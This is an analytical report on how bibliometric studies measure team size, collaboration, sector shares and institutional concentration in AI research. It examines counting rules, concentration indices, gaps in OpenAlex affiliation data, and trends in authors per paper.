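# Team size, collaboration and institutional concentration in AI research: what publication records show

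## What do studies of AI authorship count?

Bibliometrics is the statistical study of publications. Its practitioners use details such as authors' names, their employers, and the place and date of publication to measure how scientists organise their work. Many bibliometric studies examine artificial intelligence (AI), partly because the field has grown so quickly. The *AI Index Report 2026*, the yearly statistical survey from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, puts worldwide output at roughly 102,000 AI publications in 2013 and 258,000 in 2024.

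People usually consult publication records to learn how AI research is organised, including how many people it takes to write a paper, whether universities and companies work together, and whether a handful of institutions produce most of the output. Each record contains names, addresses and dates, and the rule a researcher uses to count them can change the size of a finding and sometimes its direction.

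### From a paper to a row of data

In this literature, "team size" means the number of named authors, which stands in for the number of people who did the work. *Team size matters* (Larivière, Sugimoto and colleagues, 2014), a study of 32.5 million papers from all the sciences between 1900 and 2011, repeats the old objection that some named authors did not really collaborate and some collaborators are not named. It uses the count anyway, as nearly all studies do.

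Even counting authors requires cleaning the data. arXiv, the free server where researchers post papers before peer review or without it, lists each paper's authors in a line of text. For *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration*, Maganur and Kejriwal (2026) collected about 127,000 AI papers posted there from 2021 to 2025. Before counting, they had to split each line into names and remove place names, institutions and fragments of email addresses.

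Studies also count affiliations, the institutions that authors give. Maganur and Kejriwal looked up each paper in OpenAlex, a free catalogue of scholarly papers, authors and institutions, and used the web version of the paper when the catalogue had no entry. OpenAlex can infer an affiliation from an author's recent publications instead of taking it from the paper, so a researcher who has just left a university for a company may still be listed at the university.

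Studies then use the affiliation to assign a sector (academia, industry, government or nonprofit), but they define these sectors differently. Maganur and Kejriwal used a language model, GPT-4o-mini, to label each paper academic, industry, mixed or unknown from its affiliation text. On 100 papers that they checked by hand, the model was right 87% of the time. In a second pass, they also gave the model the authors' email domains, which raised this to 93%. That pass counted addresses ending in .gov or .mil as academic. Stanford HAI keeps government as a separate sector, so a paper from an American national laboratory can be academic in one dataset and governmental in the other.

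Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields*, used a cruder method. They searched the affiliation text for 171 keywords, such as "inc", "corp" and the names of large companies, and counted a paper as an industry collaboration if it contained any of them. A paper written entirely inside Google therefore counts as a collaboration with industry. Maganur and Kejriwal require a mixed paper to have at least one academic and one industry affiliation, which is closer to what most readers will have in mind.

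Studies use authors' affiliations to identify both countries and collaboration between institutions. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) points out in its *OpenAlex* methodological note that where researchers commonly hold two posts, one person with two affiliations can look like two institutions working together. Many records have no affiliation, a problem covered in the next section.

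The last item is the venue, which may be a journal, a conference or a preprint server. Stanford HAI found that OpenAlex's fields for a paper's type sometimes contradict one another, so it matched the records to DBLP, a curated index of computer science publications. Stanford HAI dates each paper by its most recent version, so a 2022 preprint that appeared in a journal in 2023 counts as a 2023 paper.

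### Why conferences and preprints matter

Most sciences publish their important results in journals and use conferences for talks about work in progress. *Beyond Journals* (Tapolcai, Jelasity and colleagues, 2026) cites a German Research Foundation report that found computer science to be the only field where conference papers play a central role. The paper gives several reasons: companies can review a year's results in one place within a few days, researchers meet collaborators and get quick feedback, and fixed deadlines make reviewing fast and predictable. The best conferences are also selective, accepting 10% to 20% of submissions. Conferences have been dominant since the early 1980s, according to an editorial quoted in *Learning to Drive on the Wrong Side of the Road* (2021), a history of publishing in American computing.

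A database built around journals will therefore miss much of the work that AI researchers rate most highly. Jinseok Kim's *Author-Based Analysis of Conference versus Journal Publication in Computer Science* (2018) notes that Scopus and Web of Science, the two large commercial databases, began to index conference proceedings only around the mid-2000s. A long time series from either one may show a jump that reflects this change in indexing more than a change in research.

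arXiv matters mainly because of speed. A preprint can precede the formal publication by months or years, which in a field that changes this quickly is the difference between a current picture and a historical one.

Most AI papers are not conference papers. Stanford HAI's chart for 2024 shows about 124,000 AI publications in journals, 62,000 at conferences and 62,500 in repositories such as arXiv. (The accompanying text gives journals 62.8% of the total, but the chart's own numbers work out at about 47%.) Conferences matter much more as venues for leading work than for the number of papers they publish. A study's choice of venues therefore determines which body of research it describes. Li and colleagues collected 106,622 full-length papers from 13 leading conferences between 2000 and 2024, well under half of what Stanford HAI counts for 2024 alone. A trend in one of these collections may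 not hold in the other, even if both are called "AI papers".

### Mean and median team size

The mean team size is the total number of author names divided by the number of papers. Li and colleagues write it as the sum of j × f(j), divided by N, where f(j) is the number of papers with j authors and N is the number of papers. The median is the team size of the middle paper when the papers are sorted by number of authors.

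If nine papers have 4 authors each and a tenth has 100, the median is 4 authors and the mean is 13.6, which is not close to the number of authors on any of the papers.

Author counts are skewed towards high values, because a paper must have at least one author but has no upper limit. In the natural and medical sciences, Larivière and colleagues found that papers with more than 20 authors rose from 0.04% of the total in 1980 to 0.5% in 2011. If the papers in that 0.5% had 100 authors each, they would add about half an author to the mean across all papers but leave the median unchanged. Larivière and colleagues avoid this problem by reporting the share of papers in each size class (one author, two, three, four to five, and so on).

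Many studies of AI authorship give only the mean number of authors per paper. Maganur and Kejriwal also give the standard deviation and standard error, which help somewhat, but a small standard error shows only that the mean is precise, not that it describes a typical paper. The mean can rise because ordinary teams have grown or because a few author lists have become very long, and readers need the median or the full distribution to tell which.

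### Full and fractional counting

*Field-normalized citation impact indicators and the choice of an appropriate counting method* (Waltman and van Eck, 2015) describes the two main ways to credit a paper with authors at three institutions. Full counting gives each institution one credit, while fractional counting splits one credit among them.

Suppose there are four papers: the first is from institution A alone, the second from A and B, the third from A, B and C, and the fourth from C alone. If each paper's credit is split equally among its institutions, A's fractional count is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 = 1.83. The last column gives the Herfindahl index, a measure of concentration whose formula follows.

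| Rule | A | B | C | Total credits | Herfindahl index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full counting | 3 | 2 | 2 | 7 | 0.347 |
| Fractional counting | 1.83 | 0.83 | 1.33 | 4 | 0.365 |

Full counting turns four papers into seven credits and leaves B and C tied. Fractional counting keeps the total at four and puts C ahead, because C has a paper to itself and B does not. It also makes this small system look slightly more concentrated. It would make a system look less concentrated if the leading institution appeared on many papers, always with many partners, because that institution would get a much smaller share of the credit.

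The difference between full and fractional counts matters most for trends. If two universities write ten papers each on their own and later write twenty papers together, each university's full count doubles from 10 to 20, while its fractional count stays at 10. In a field where collaboration is growing, full counts therefore rise faster than the number of papers.

Fractional counting also has several versions. Waltman and van Eck describe a paper with ten authors, nine at one organisation and one at another. Splitting the credit equally between organisations gives each 0.5, while splitting it by author gives 0.9 and 0.1. They prefer to split by author or by address, on the reasonable assumption that nine people usually contribute more than one person does. The OECD also splits by author, so a paper with four authors in the United States, one in China and one in France counts as 4/6 for the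 United States and 1/6 each for China and France.

Hung (2025), in *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025*, uses the OECD's figures and calls fractional counting the "gold standard" for measuring each contributor's proportional share. That description is fair for shares of output. Waltman and van Eck make a narrower case for fractional counting, based on citation comparisons between fields. Full counting includes a co-authored paper several times, and since such papers also tend to attract more citations, it makes fields with a lot of co-authorship look better than they should. Full counting is the right rule for questions about participation, such as how many AI papers had at least one author from a particular university.

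Stanford HAI uses full counting for both countries and sectors, so a paper by a university and a company counts once for each sector. Its sector shares for 2024 add up to 100%, so they must be shares of the total count, not of papers. Industry's share is 11.5%, but the proportion of AI papers with a company author will be somewhat higher, because there are fewer papers than counts.

### Three formulas for concentration

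Once each institution has a count, a single number can summarise how unevenly output is distributed among them. Let x₁, x₂, … xₙ be the counts of n institutions, sorted from smallest to largest, and T their total.

- The top-k share is the sum of the k largest counts, divided by T.
- The Herfindahl index is the sum of the squared shares: (x₁/T)² + (x₂/T)² + … + (xₙ/T)². It equals 1 when one institution has everything and 1/n when all n are equal.
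- The Gini coefficient is 2(1·x₁ + 2·x₂ + … + n·xₙ) / (n·T) − (n + 1)/n. It is 0 when all the counts are equal and approaches 1 when one institution out of many has nearly everything.

They can disagree, and not only in marginal cases. For example, three institutions might publish 10 papers each, and then 30 newcomers might publish one each.

| | Three institutions | With 30 newcomers |
|---|---|---|
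| Total papers | 30 | 60 |
| Top-3 share | 100% | 50% |
| Herfindahl index | 0.33 | 0.09 |
| Gini coefficient | 0 | 0.41 |

The field has become less concentrated, as measured by the top-3 share and the Herfindahl index, but also more unequal, as measured by the Gini coefficient. The Gini coefficient compares the institutions present with one another, so it rose when small institutions joined the original three, which had equal output. The Herfindahl index is sensitive to how many institutions share the output. Its reciprocal is the number of equal-sized producers that would give the same index, which here rises from 3 to about 11.

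A higher Gini coefficient therefore doesn't reliably mean that fewer actors are involved, though it is often read that way. *The anatomy of Green AI technologies* (2025), a study of patents, takes higher values to mean that innovation lies "in the hands of fewer actors". In the example above, the coefficient rose while the number of actors increased from 3 to 33.

The Gini coefficient also depends on which institutions are included. If the 30 newcomers had been counted from the start with zero papers each, the coefficient would have begun at 0.91, and their first papers would have *lowered* it to 0.41. Bibliometric studies normally leave out institutions with no papers because databases have no record of them, and this omission can determine the result. In *Whose fairness?*, Shrestha, Gautam and colleagues (2026) examined 692 papers on bias in AI. They found a Gini coefficient of 0.59 across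 703 institutions when they counted all authors, and 0.39 across 369 institutions when they counted only first authors. They concluded that institutions share the leadership of papers more evenly than they share participation. But every first author is also an author, so the second calculation leaves out the 334 institutions that never led a paper. Including them with zero papers raises the first-author coefficient to about 0.68, above the 0.59 for all authors, which reverses the conclusion.

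The Gini coefficient also depends on the unit counted and the time window. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026), which tracks the use of AI in mathematical research, reports a coefficient of 0.449 among authors and 0.606 among their institutions for the same sample. Both figures pool data from March to August 2026, which raises them because each added month widens the gap between regular and occasional contributors. A coefficient for one year is therefore not comparable with one for ten years.

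### Output, influence and means

Writers on AI use "concentration" to mean at least three different things. The formulas above measure inequality in output when the counts are of papers.

The same formulas measure unequal influence when applied to citations instead of papers. *Has ACL Lost Its Crown?* (2025) computes a yearly Gini coefficient for how citations are distributed among the papers at each of several leading AI conferences. A high value means that a few papers receive most of the citations. *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* (2026) computes the coefficient for all citations in a calendar year, and separately for keywords, to see whether researchers are crowding into the same topics.

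Citations are usually far more uneven than output. In the collection that Shrestha and colleagues studied, the median paper had 9 citations and the mean was 93.5. Three of the 692 papers received more than a fifth of all citations. Across 11 countries, the number of papers had almost no correlation with the median number of citations (0.07), but 11 countries are too few to be conclusive.

The third sense is unequal access to the means of doing research: skilled people, computing power and data. Maganur and Kejriwal mention the worry about a "compute divide", in which the cost of training large models marginalizes universities. Author lists don't record any of this directly, and the indirect signs conflict. According to Stanford HAI, industry contributed 19 of the year's 100 most-cited AI papers in 2022 but only 6 in 2024. Over the same period, industry's share kept growing on a list of notable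 AI models that the research group Epoch AI compiles by hand.

The figure of 6 must leave out papers that companies wrote together with universities, because Google alone had authors on 7 of the top 100 papers in 2024. A company that trains a large model and publishes nothing about it also expands its means of research, but adds no papers or citations to any of these counts.

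## Which databases record AI authorship, and where do they fail?

Every count of AI authorship depends on who wrote each paper and where they worked. Databases mostly get the number of names right, but their affiliation data is far less reliable because many publishers don't pass it on and authors change jobs.

### What each source contains

| Source | What it covers | Where affiliations come from | Main weakness |
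|---|---|---|---|
| DBLP | Computer science journals and conferences | It has none for individual papers | Needs a second source |
| CSRankings | Selected conferences, using DBLP's records | A list of current university faculty | Omits companies; a professor's old papers move to the new university |
| OpenAlex | All sciences, free | Publishers' records, websites and inference | Many recent records have no affiliation |
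| Scopus, Web of Science | Selected journals and proceedings, by subscription | Addresses printed on the paper | Patchy for conferences and preprints |
| Dimensions | All sciences, partly free | Publishers' records and full texts | Gaps similar to those in OpenAlex |
| Semantic Scholar | All sciences, strong in computer science | Mainly authors' own profiles | Good for citations, thin on affiliations |
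| arXiv | Preprints | An optional field | Usually blank |
| OpenReview | Conferences that use it for peer review | Career histories that authors enter | Histories change after the paper appears |
| PDFs | Any paper with a public text | The title page | Slow to extract, because layouts differ |

Researchers usually combine several of these databases. Li and colleagues took their list of conferences from CSRankings, collected the papers' digital object identifiers (DOIs) from DBLP, and used the DOIs to fetch records from OpenAlex. This method misses papers without a DOI, which is a permanent code that a publisher registers for a paper. *Has ACL Lost Its Crown?* started from the titles in the official proceedings and matched 99.3% of them in Semantic Scholar. This coverage is high, but the study needed citations rather than affiliations.

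### What counts as an AI paper

The number of AI publications can vary severalfold depending on how "AI" is defined. Stanford HAI runs a text classifier over the titles and abstracts of English-language computer science papers. It first finds exact matches to a list of 15,000 topics, then related wording, and finally adds the broader areas those topics belong to. This method yields about 258,000 AI publications in 2024, or 40.9% of all computer science publications in OpenAlex.

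Maganur and Kejriwal used arXiv's cs.AI category, which authors choose when they upload a paper. They found 33,061 papers for the same year, about an eighth as many. Their collection includes papers that belong mainly to machine learning, computer vision or language processing, but only if the authors also listed them under cs.AI.

The OECD's definition, which Hung uses, lies between a topic search and a fixed list of venues. It includes a paper if OpenAlex has tagged it "AI" or "machine learning". Papers on language, speech or vision count only if they also have one of those two tags, a rule Hung describes as conservative.

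The definition can also change the shares of countries and companies, not just the totals.

### How OpenAlex assigns an institution

Stanford HAI, the OECD, Li and colleagues, and Maganur and Kejriwal all rely on OpenAlex to some extent, so its errors recur across the literature. According to its help page, OpenAlex gets affiliations mainly from Crossref (the registry where publishers deposit details of their papers), the medical index PubMed, publishers' websites, and Microsoft Academic Graph, a discontinued predecessor.

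These sources supply a line of text, such as "MIT, Boston, USA", which OpenAlex converts into an institution in three steps. A neural network predicts the institution, a monthly script corrects common mistakes, and another program compares the text with a public registry of research organisations. OpenAlex has not updated the neural network since April 2023, so the network can't predict any institution added since then. Only the later steps can identify a company such as DeepSeek, founded in July 2023.

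On one set of test strings, OpenAlex measured that its system found about 92% of the institutions it should have found (recall), and that about 93% of those it assigned were correct (precision). This is a good result, but it applies only where there is text to read.

Li and colleagues' list of highly cited papers, drawn from OpenAlex, places *Sentence-BERT*'s first author at "Ubiquitous Energy", an American solar technology company. The author actually worked at the Ubiquitous Knowledge Processing Lab at a university in Darmstadt, Germany. An error like this gives the paper the wrong institution, sector and country.

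McCurley (2025), in *bad data quality for affiliations*, a thread on the OpenAlex users' forum, reported being listed at an Israeli institute despite having no connection to it. In the replies, Simon van Bellen described checking records from Érudit, a Canadian platform with about 350 journals, mostly in the social sciences and humanities. OpenAlex had the affiliations right for 61% of article-author pairs. It had no correct affiliation for 26%, apparently because its software looked for footnotes that Érudit's standard cover page doesn't use.

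Euan Adie, whose company uses the data commercially, was more positive. In Adie's test sets, about 80% of articles had correct affiliations, about the same as in Dimensions, and most of the rest had missing affiliations rather than wrong ones. Neither check covered AI conferences specifically, but they suggest that accuracy depends heavily on the publisher and that changing databases may not solve the problem.

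### Affiliations missing since 2024

The missing data became a much larger problem in 2024. *Decreasing affiliation metadata coverage in OpenAlex* (Jahn, 2025) examined 13.5 million journal articles published by 25 publishers between 2018 and 2025. It compared two snapshots (dated copies of the whole database), one from September 2025 and one from after the release of a new version of OpenAlex, called Walden, that November.

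| Snapshot | 2023 articles with an institution | 2025 articles with an institution |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 95% | 61% |
| Walden | 84% | 54% |

In the table, recent articles have fewer affiliations than older ones. The new version, Walden, also lost affiliations for articles from 2023 that the old version had. Across all years, Walden had affiliations for about 1.28 million fewer articles in the same set. A researcher who repeats an analysis with Walden may therefore get a different result, even for a year that ended long ago.

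Much of the loss comes from Elsevier. Under Walden, 6.3% of its 2025 articles had a recorded institution, compared with 94% of its 2023 articles in the earlier snapshot. Jahn notes that Elsevier and Springer Nature don't share affiliations through Crossref, while Wiley does, and Wiley's coverage stayed stable. The missing Crossref data can't fully explain the drop, because coverage also fell between the two snapshots for the same Elsevier articles. Jahn also suspects technical faults in OpenAlex.

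Some of the missing affiliations may reappear. When Jahn looked up 500 of the affected Elsevier articles in mid-December 2025, about a quarter had regained an affiliation. Author names did not disappear in the same way, so counts of team size should still be reliable, but any recent trend in institutions, sectors or countries needs checking.

Fattori (2026), in *Affiliation loss in 100+ authors works*, found that a search of OpenAlex by institution checks only the first 100 authors of each paper. A search for Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam's papers missed a physics paper with 337 authors because the author from that university was listed after the first 100. Where authors are listed alphabetically, this limit puts institutions at a disadvantage if their researchers' names come late in the alphabet.

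OpenAlex still holds these affiliations. Another user in the thread showed that a paper's individual record lists every author, and a full snapshot also avoids the limit. Few AI papers have more than 100 authors, but a study of large projects that relies on the ordinary search could miss many participants.

### Why China's share is 18% in one source and 36% in another

Stanford HAI puts China's share of AI publications in 2024 at 17.8%, and Hung puts it at 35.9% in 2025. Both figures come from OpenAlex, and most of the difference is due to missing affiliations.

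In Stanford HAI's data, 39.3% of the 2024 total has no known country. Stanford HAI attributes the recent jump in this group to metadata changes, but still includes the group when calculating each country's share. Hung's percentages add up to 100% across countries, so they include no unknown group. To compare the two, we can divide Stanford HAI's 17.76% for China by the 60.75% of its total that has a known country.

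| Figure | China's share |
|---|---|
| Stanford HAI, 2024, as published | 17.8% |
| Stanford HAI, 2024, without unknowns | 29.2% |
| Hung, 2024 | 33.1% |
| Hung, 2025 (part of the year) | 35.9% |

Leaving out the unknowns removes about 11.5 points of the 18-point gap, and comparing the same year removes another 2.8. That leaves about four points for the remaining differences, mainly the definition of AI and the counting rule. Stanford HAI uses full counting, while Hung uses fractional counting. Fractional counting favours countries whose researchers write mostly with one another, so it could raise China's share if Chinese authors have fewer foreign co-authors than Europeans do.

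The same correction raises the US share in 2024 from 7.3% to 12.0%, reasonably close to the 11.2% that Hung's figures imply. But it assumes that the papers without a country have the same mix of countries as the rest. Jahn's results give reason to doubt this, because coverage varies widely by publisher. China's share would be 17.8% if none of these papers were Chinese and 57% if all of them were. Neither extreme is plausible, but the range shows how much the figure depends on the missing country data.

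In its breakdown by sector, however, Stanford HAI leaves out the unknowns. Its figure of 11.5% for industry therefore covers only papers with a known affiliation, and readers can't combine it directly with the country shares.

### Did machine learning researchers stop collaborating?

Li and colleagues use three conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, to represent machine learning. They report that in 2020–2024 the share of papers with an industry author fell to 11.4%, and the average share of author pairs based in different countries fell to 4.95%. They suggest that companies had moved their research in-house or turned to other topics, and that tension between the United States and China had reduced international work.

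The first reason to suspect the data instead is that papers are missing. Li and colleagues have 23,135 papers from ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS since 2000, while *Has ACL Lost Its Crown?* counts 26,392 at ICLR and NeurIPS alone between 2014 and 2024. Timing explains part of the difference, because Li and colleagues stopped collecting in mid-2024, before that year's NeurIPS, which accepted about 4,000 papers. But even after subtracting those from the ICLR and NeurIPS count, fewer than 1,000 of Li and colleagues' papers could be from ICML over the whole period, and ICML accepted more than 1,800 in 2023 alone.

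The likely cause is that conferences differ in their use of DOIs. ICLR papers appear on OpenReview and recent ICML papers in the *Proceedings of Machine Learning Research*, usually without DOIs. NeurIPS papers also lacked them for most of the period. By contrast, the main computer vision conferences publish through IEEE and Springer, which routinely register DOIs.

Some of the machine learning records also seem to describe a different version of the paper. The image recognition paper by Alex Krizhevsky and colleagues appeared at NeurIPS in 2012, but Li and colleagues date it to 2017, when a magazine reprinted it. They also date *Generative Adversarial Nets*, from 2014, to 2017. The record for an ICLR 2019 paper by Sirui Xie and colleagues has the date of its 2018 preprint and no affiliation. *Faster R-CNN* appears twice, once with its first author at a Chinese university and once with its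 first author at Microsoft Research.

Missing affiliations would directly produce the reported fall. A paper with no affiliation text can't match any of Li and colleagues' company keywords, but it stays in the total by which they divide. If the missing records resemble the others, then:

observed rate = true rate × share of papers with affiliations

Suppose that 30% of machine learning papers had an industry author, but only 38% of the records included affiliations. The observed rate would be 0.30 × 0.38 = 11.4%. The same gap would reduce a true cross-border rate of 13% to 4.9%. These inputs are illustrative, since Li and colleagues don't report how many affiliations are missing, but missing affiliations alone could produce both results.

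Li and colleagues need a separate explanation for each fall, and neither explanation fits the other subfields well. Political tension should have affected computer vision too, yet the share of vision papers with authors in more than one country rose to 40.1%, its highest level. Industry's involvement in computer vision also rose. The share of cross-border author pairs did decline in most subfields after 2010–2014, but much less steeply than in machine learning. The average number of authors per machine learning paper, which doesn't depend on affiliations, kept rising.

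Their supporting evidence is also weaker than it looks. They cite an earlier AI Index finding that joint US–Chinese publications grew by only 2.1% from 2020 to 2021, which is slow growth rather than a fall.

The company totals are even harder to believe. Google has the most machine learning papers of any company in their data, with 348 over 25 years. It has had more than 100 papers at a single NeurIPS, so this total is far too low even if many papers are filed under other names, such as Google Research or DeepMind. Maganur and Kejriwal's data cover a different collection of papers, but they show no sign of a collapse to 11%. In both 2024 and 2025, about 35% of their cs.AI papers with a known sector had an industry author.

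The reported collapse is therefore probably an artefact of missing data. There may also have been a smaller real decline, since some companies have become more secretive. To find out, someone would need to collect the papers from the conferences' own websites, read the affiliations from the PDFs, and count the papers with no affiliation separately.

The rows for two other subfields in Li and colleagues' table of paper counts have almost certainly been swapped. The table lists 7,280 papers for the three language conferences (ACL, EMNLP and NAACL) and 23,025 for the two web and search conferences (SIGIR and WWW). *Has ACL Lost Its Crown?* finds 14,611 long papers at the same language conferences in 2014–2024 alone, twice as many as Li and colleagues list for a period more than twice as long.

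The mistake seems to be confined to that table, because the lists of highly cited papers are under the right headings. But the language results also have missing affiliations. BERT and BART, language models from Google and Facebook, have no institution listed for their first authors. If their co-authors' affiliations are also missing, the study counts both papers as having no industry involvement.

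### When an old paper gets a new employer

Another problem is that a university paper can later be recorded as a company paper. The 2012 image recognition paper was written at the University of Toronto, but Li and colleagues list the first author's institution as Google.

OpenReview profiles can cause the same error on a larger scale. Authors enter their own career histories, usually with start and end dates, and update them when they move. If a researcher downloads the profiles in 2026 and uses everyone's current job, a student who published at ICLR in 2022 and later joined a company is counted as an industry author of the 2022 paper, an error called profile drift.

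Using authors' current jobs instead of their jobs at publication distorts industry's share if more people move in one direction than the other. Suppose that a conference had 800 university authors and 200 company authors, and that 15% of the first group have since joined companies while 5% of the second have joined universities. Counting by current jobs gives 200 + 120 − 10 = 310 company authors, so industry's share appears to be 31% instead of 20%. People who published at older conferences have had more time to change jobs, so the error can inflate industry's share more in earlier years and hide a real increase.

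The remedy is to take each author's affiliation from the job whose dates include the paper's submission date. This works only if authors have kept their job histories complete, so it helps to check a sample against the PDFs. CSRankings deliberately assigns papers to professors' current universities, which helps students choose a department but doesn't show where the research was done.

### How well do language models label institutions?

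A correct affiliation still has to be classified by sector. Maganur and Kejriwal tried two other language models on the 100 papers they used to check GPT-4o-mini. The email-domain pass applied only when the first pass found no clear university or company.

| Model | Affiliation text | With email domains |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 87% | 93% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91% | 94% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86% | 91% |

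They chose GPT-4o-mini because it was cheap, and labelling the whole collection cost $19.62. Newer models would probably make fewer mistakes. With only 100 papers, the improvement from 87% to 93% amounts to six papers. The researchers also added the second pass in response to problems they found during testing, so accuracy on new papers could be somewhat lower.

An error rate of 7% also matters more for small groups than for large ones. In 2025, the model assigned a sector to about 28,400 papers, of which 2,594 were industry-only. If 7% of the labels were wrong, nearly 2,000 papers would be in the wrong sector. Most of those errors might not involve industry-only papers, but even a modest share of them could noticeably change the industry-only total.

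The accuracy figure also doesn't reflect the missing data, because "unknown" was a permitted label. A model that labels a paper "unknown" when its record is blank is correct, but that label is no use for measuring sectors. Unknown papers made up 29% of the collection in 2024 and 37% in 2025.

To correct for this, Maganur and Kejriwal inspected 50 of the unknown papers from each year and assigned the rest at random in the same proportions. In the 2025 sample, 62% were academic and 30% were mixed, up from 20% in 2024. This is better than ignoring the unknowns, but the sample is small. The 30% has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points, or roughly 2,000 of the 16,462 unknown papers in either direction.

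The correction raises the growth in the number of mixed papers between 2024 and 2025 from 16% to 48%. The number increases either way, but the size of the increase depends heavily on the 100 papers that Maganur and Kejriwal inspected for those two years. They describe the growth patterns as robust to the adjustment, which is true only of the direction.

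## How many people now write an AI paper?

A typical AI paper now has four or five authors. The mean is higher, about 5.5 in the largest recent collection of AI preprints, and has been rising for decades.

### Growth since 1990

The longest detailed series covers computer science as a whole. *Author Growth Outstrips Publication Growth in Computer Science* (Blackburn, McKinley and Xie, 2019) covers conferences and workshops sponsored by the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM). The mean rose from 2.1 authors per paper in 1990 to 3.4 in 2012, and the share of papers with at least four authors rose from 6% to 23%. AI was close to the average, with 3.3 authors per paper in 2012 at events sponsored by the ACM's AI group. The mean was 2.7 in theory and 4.2 in networking.

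Li and colleagues found that the mean number of authors per paper at AAAI and IJCAI, two general AI conferences, rose from 2.5 in 2000–2004 to 4.5 in 2020–2024. AI teams grew about as fast as teams in computer science as a whole, for which *Shifting norms in scholarly publications* (2025) reports a mean of 2.6 authors in 2000 and 4.6 in 2024. At NeurIPS, the mean roughly tripled between 1987 and 2024, according to *Machine Learning Research Has Outpaced Its Communication Norms and NeurIPS Should Act* (2026).

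| Papers | Earlier mean | Later mean | Increase per year | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACM proceedings, 1990 and 2012 | 2.1 | 3.4 | 0.06 | Blackburn and colleagues |
| Computer science, 2000 and 2024 | 2.6 | 4.6 | 0.08 | *Shifting norms in scholarly publications* |
| AAAI and IJCAI, 2000–04 and 2020–24 | 2.50 | 4.54 | 0.10 | Li and colleagues |
| Web and search conferences, same periods | 3.10 | 5.13 | 0.10 | Li and colleagues |
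| cs.AI preprints, 2021 and 2025 | 4.38 | 5.55 | 0.29 | Maganur and Kejriwal |

The preprint mean rose about three times as fast as the conference means. Growth may have accelerated, but the two kinds of collection aren't directly comparable, and a few very long author lists strongly affect the preprint figures.

*Shifting norms in scholarly publications* found that team size has grown since 2000 in every field it examined. More recently, AI may have diverged from other fields. Matsui (2026), in *Return of the solo author*, used OpenAlex to study 26 fields and found that mean team size levelled off or began to fall in most of them after late 2022. In Maganur and Kejriwal's AI preprints, the mean kept rising, from 4.98 in 2023 to 5.32 in 2024 and 5.55 in 2025. The comparison is loose, because Matsui's main results are for peer-reviewed papers, which appear later than preprints.

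A higher mean also doesn't require a matching increase in the number of researchers, because the same people can put their names on more papers. An accounting rule in Li, Niu and colleagues (2026), *Behind the Paper Explosion*, makes this easy to check:

mean team size = (number of different authors ÷ number of papers) × mean papers per author

The ACM proceedings had 4,865 different authors and 2,650 papers in 1990, or 1.84 authors per paper. In 2012 they had 35,725 authors and 14,521 papers, or 2.46 per paper. Over the same period, the average author's output rose from 1.2 papers a year to 1.4. Teams therefore grew mostly because the number of researchers grew faster than the number of papers, and partly because each researcher appeared on more papers.

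### Did companies drive the recent growth?

Maganur and Kejriwal have the most detailed recent figures. They calculated the average number of authors per cs.AI preprint in their dataset by year and sector, then compared 2021 with 2025 using Welch's t-test, which allows the two groups to differ in size and spread.

| Sector | Mean, 2021 | Mean, 2025 | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academic only | 3.84 | 4.77 | 0.33 |
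| Industry only | 4.63 | 7.73 | 0.18 |
| Mixed | 5.70 | 7.01 | 0.27 |
| Unknown | 4.22 | 5.42 | 0.15 |
| All papers | 4.38 | 5.55 | 0.17 |

All five increases are statistically significant, as expected with so many papers. Cohen's d measures the size of a change as the difference between two means divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the values vary. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium, so the overall change counts as small.

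The average number of authors per paper rose by 1.17, or 27%, between 2021 and 2025, but d is low partly because author counts became much more varied. Multiplying the published standard errors by the square root of the number of papers gives a standard deviation of about 3.4 authors in 2021 and 9.1 in 2025. Using only the 2021 standard deviation, d would be about 0.35.

The effect of outliers is clearest in the industry figures. Industry papers in 2025 had a standard deviation of about 24 authors, three times the mean, which is only possible if a few papers had extremely long author lists. A single paper with 1,000 authors would raise that year's industry mean by nearly 0.4. The 2024 mean of 8.04 has a margin of error of about 1.5 authors, so the dip to 7.73 in 2025 may be noise. Academic papers had a standard deviation of only 3.4 in 2025, which makes their smaller increase better evidence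 that ordinary teams grew.

Maganur and Kejriwal attribute the overall growth mainly to industry participation and mixed papers. This could mean that papers from these sectors, which have larger teams, became a larger share of the total. To test that, we can hold each sector's share of papers at its 2021 level and change only the team sizes. The table uses Maganur and Kejriwal's adjusted figures, which distribute papers whose sector is unknown among the other three.

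| Sector | Share of papers, 2021 | Mean, 2021 | Mean, 2025 | Contribution to growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academic | 64.4% | 3.97 | 5.00 | 0.644 × 1.03 = 0.66 |
| Industry | 9.0% | 4.48 | 6.95 | 0.090 × 2.47 = 0.22 |
| Mixed | 26.6% | 5.34 | 6.38 | 0.266 × 1.04 = 0.28 |

With the 2021 shares and the 2025 means, the overall mean would have been:

0.644 × 5.00 + 0.090 × 6.95 + 0.266 × 6.38 = 5.54

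The actual mean was 5.55, so changes in the mix of sectors added only about 0.01 authors per paper. Industry and mixed papers together rose only from 35.6% of the total in 2021 to 36.3% in 2025. Nearly all the growth in the mean happened within sectors, and academic papers accounted for about 57% of it, mixed papers 24% and industry papers 19%.

The 57% academic contribution is less certain than the other results because randomly assigning papers of unknown sector makes average team sizes in the three sectors look more alike than they are. Using only papers with an identified sector lowers it to 47%. Industry and mixed papers together then contribute slightly more than half, but still because their teams grew, since their combined share of the identified papers fell from 38% to 35%.

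Company teams grew the most, so industry's share of the rise in mean team size was larger than its small share of papers. But university teams also grew substantially, and would have raised the overall mean even if company teams had stayed the same size.

Mixed papers have larger teams than academic papers, but collaboration across sectors doesn't explain all of the difference. Some of it arises because a paper with ten authors is more likely than one with two to include both a university and a company researcher, even if nobody set out to collaborate across sectors.

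### Medians and subfields

Maganur and Kejriwal give no medians, but the conference data suggest that typical teams are not much smaller than the means imply. For 2020–2024, Li and colleagues report a median of 5 authors at the web and search conferences, where the mean was 5.1. The median at the language conferences was 4, and the average of the medians for all five subfields was 4.4. Poleg's *Authors per AI Research Paper* charts the mean and median for AI articles in OpenAlex from 1990 to 2025 and shows that teams are larger than they were three decades ago.

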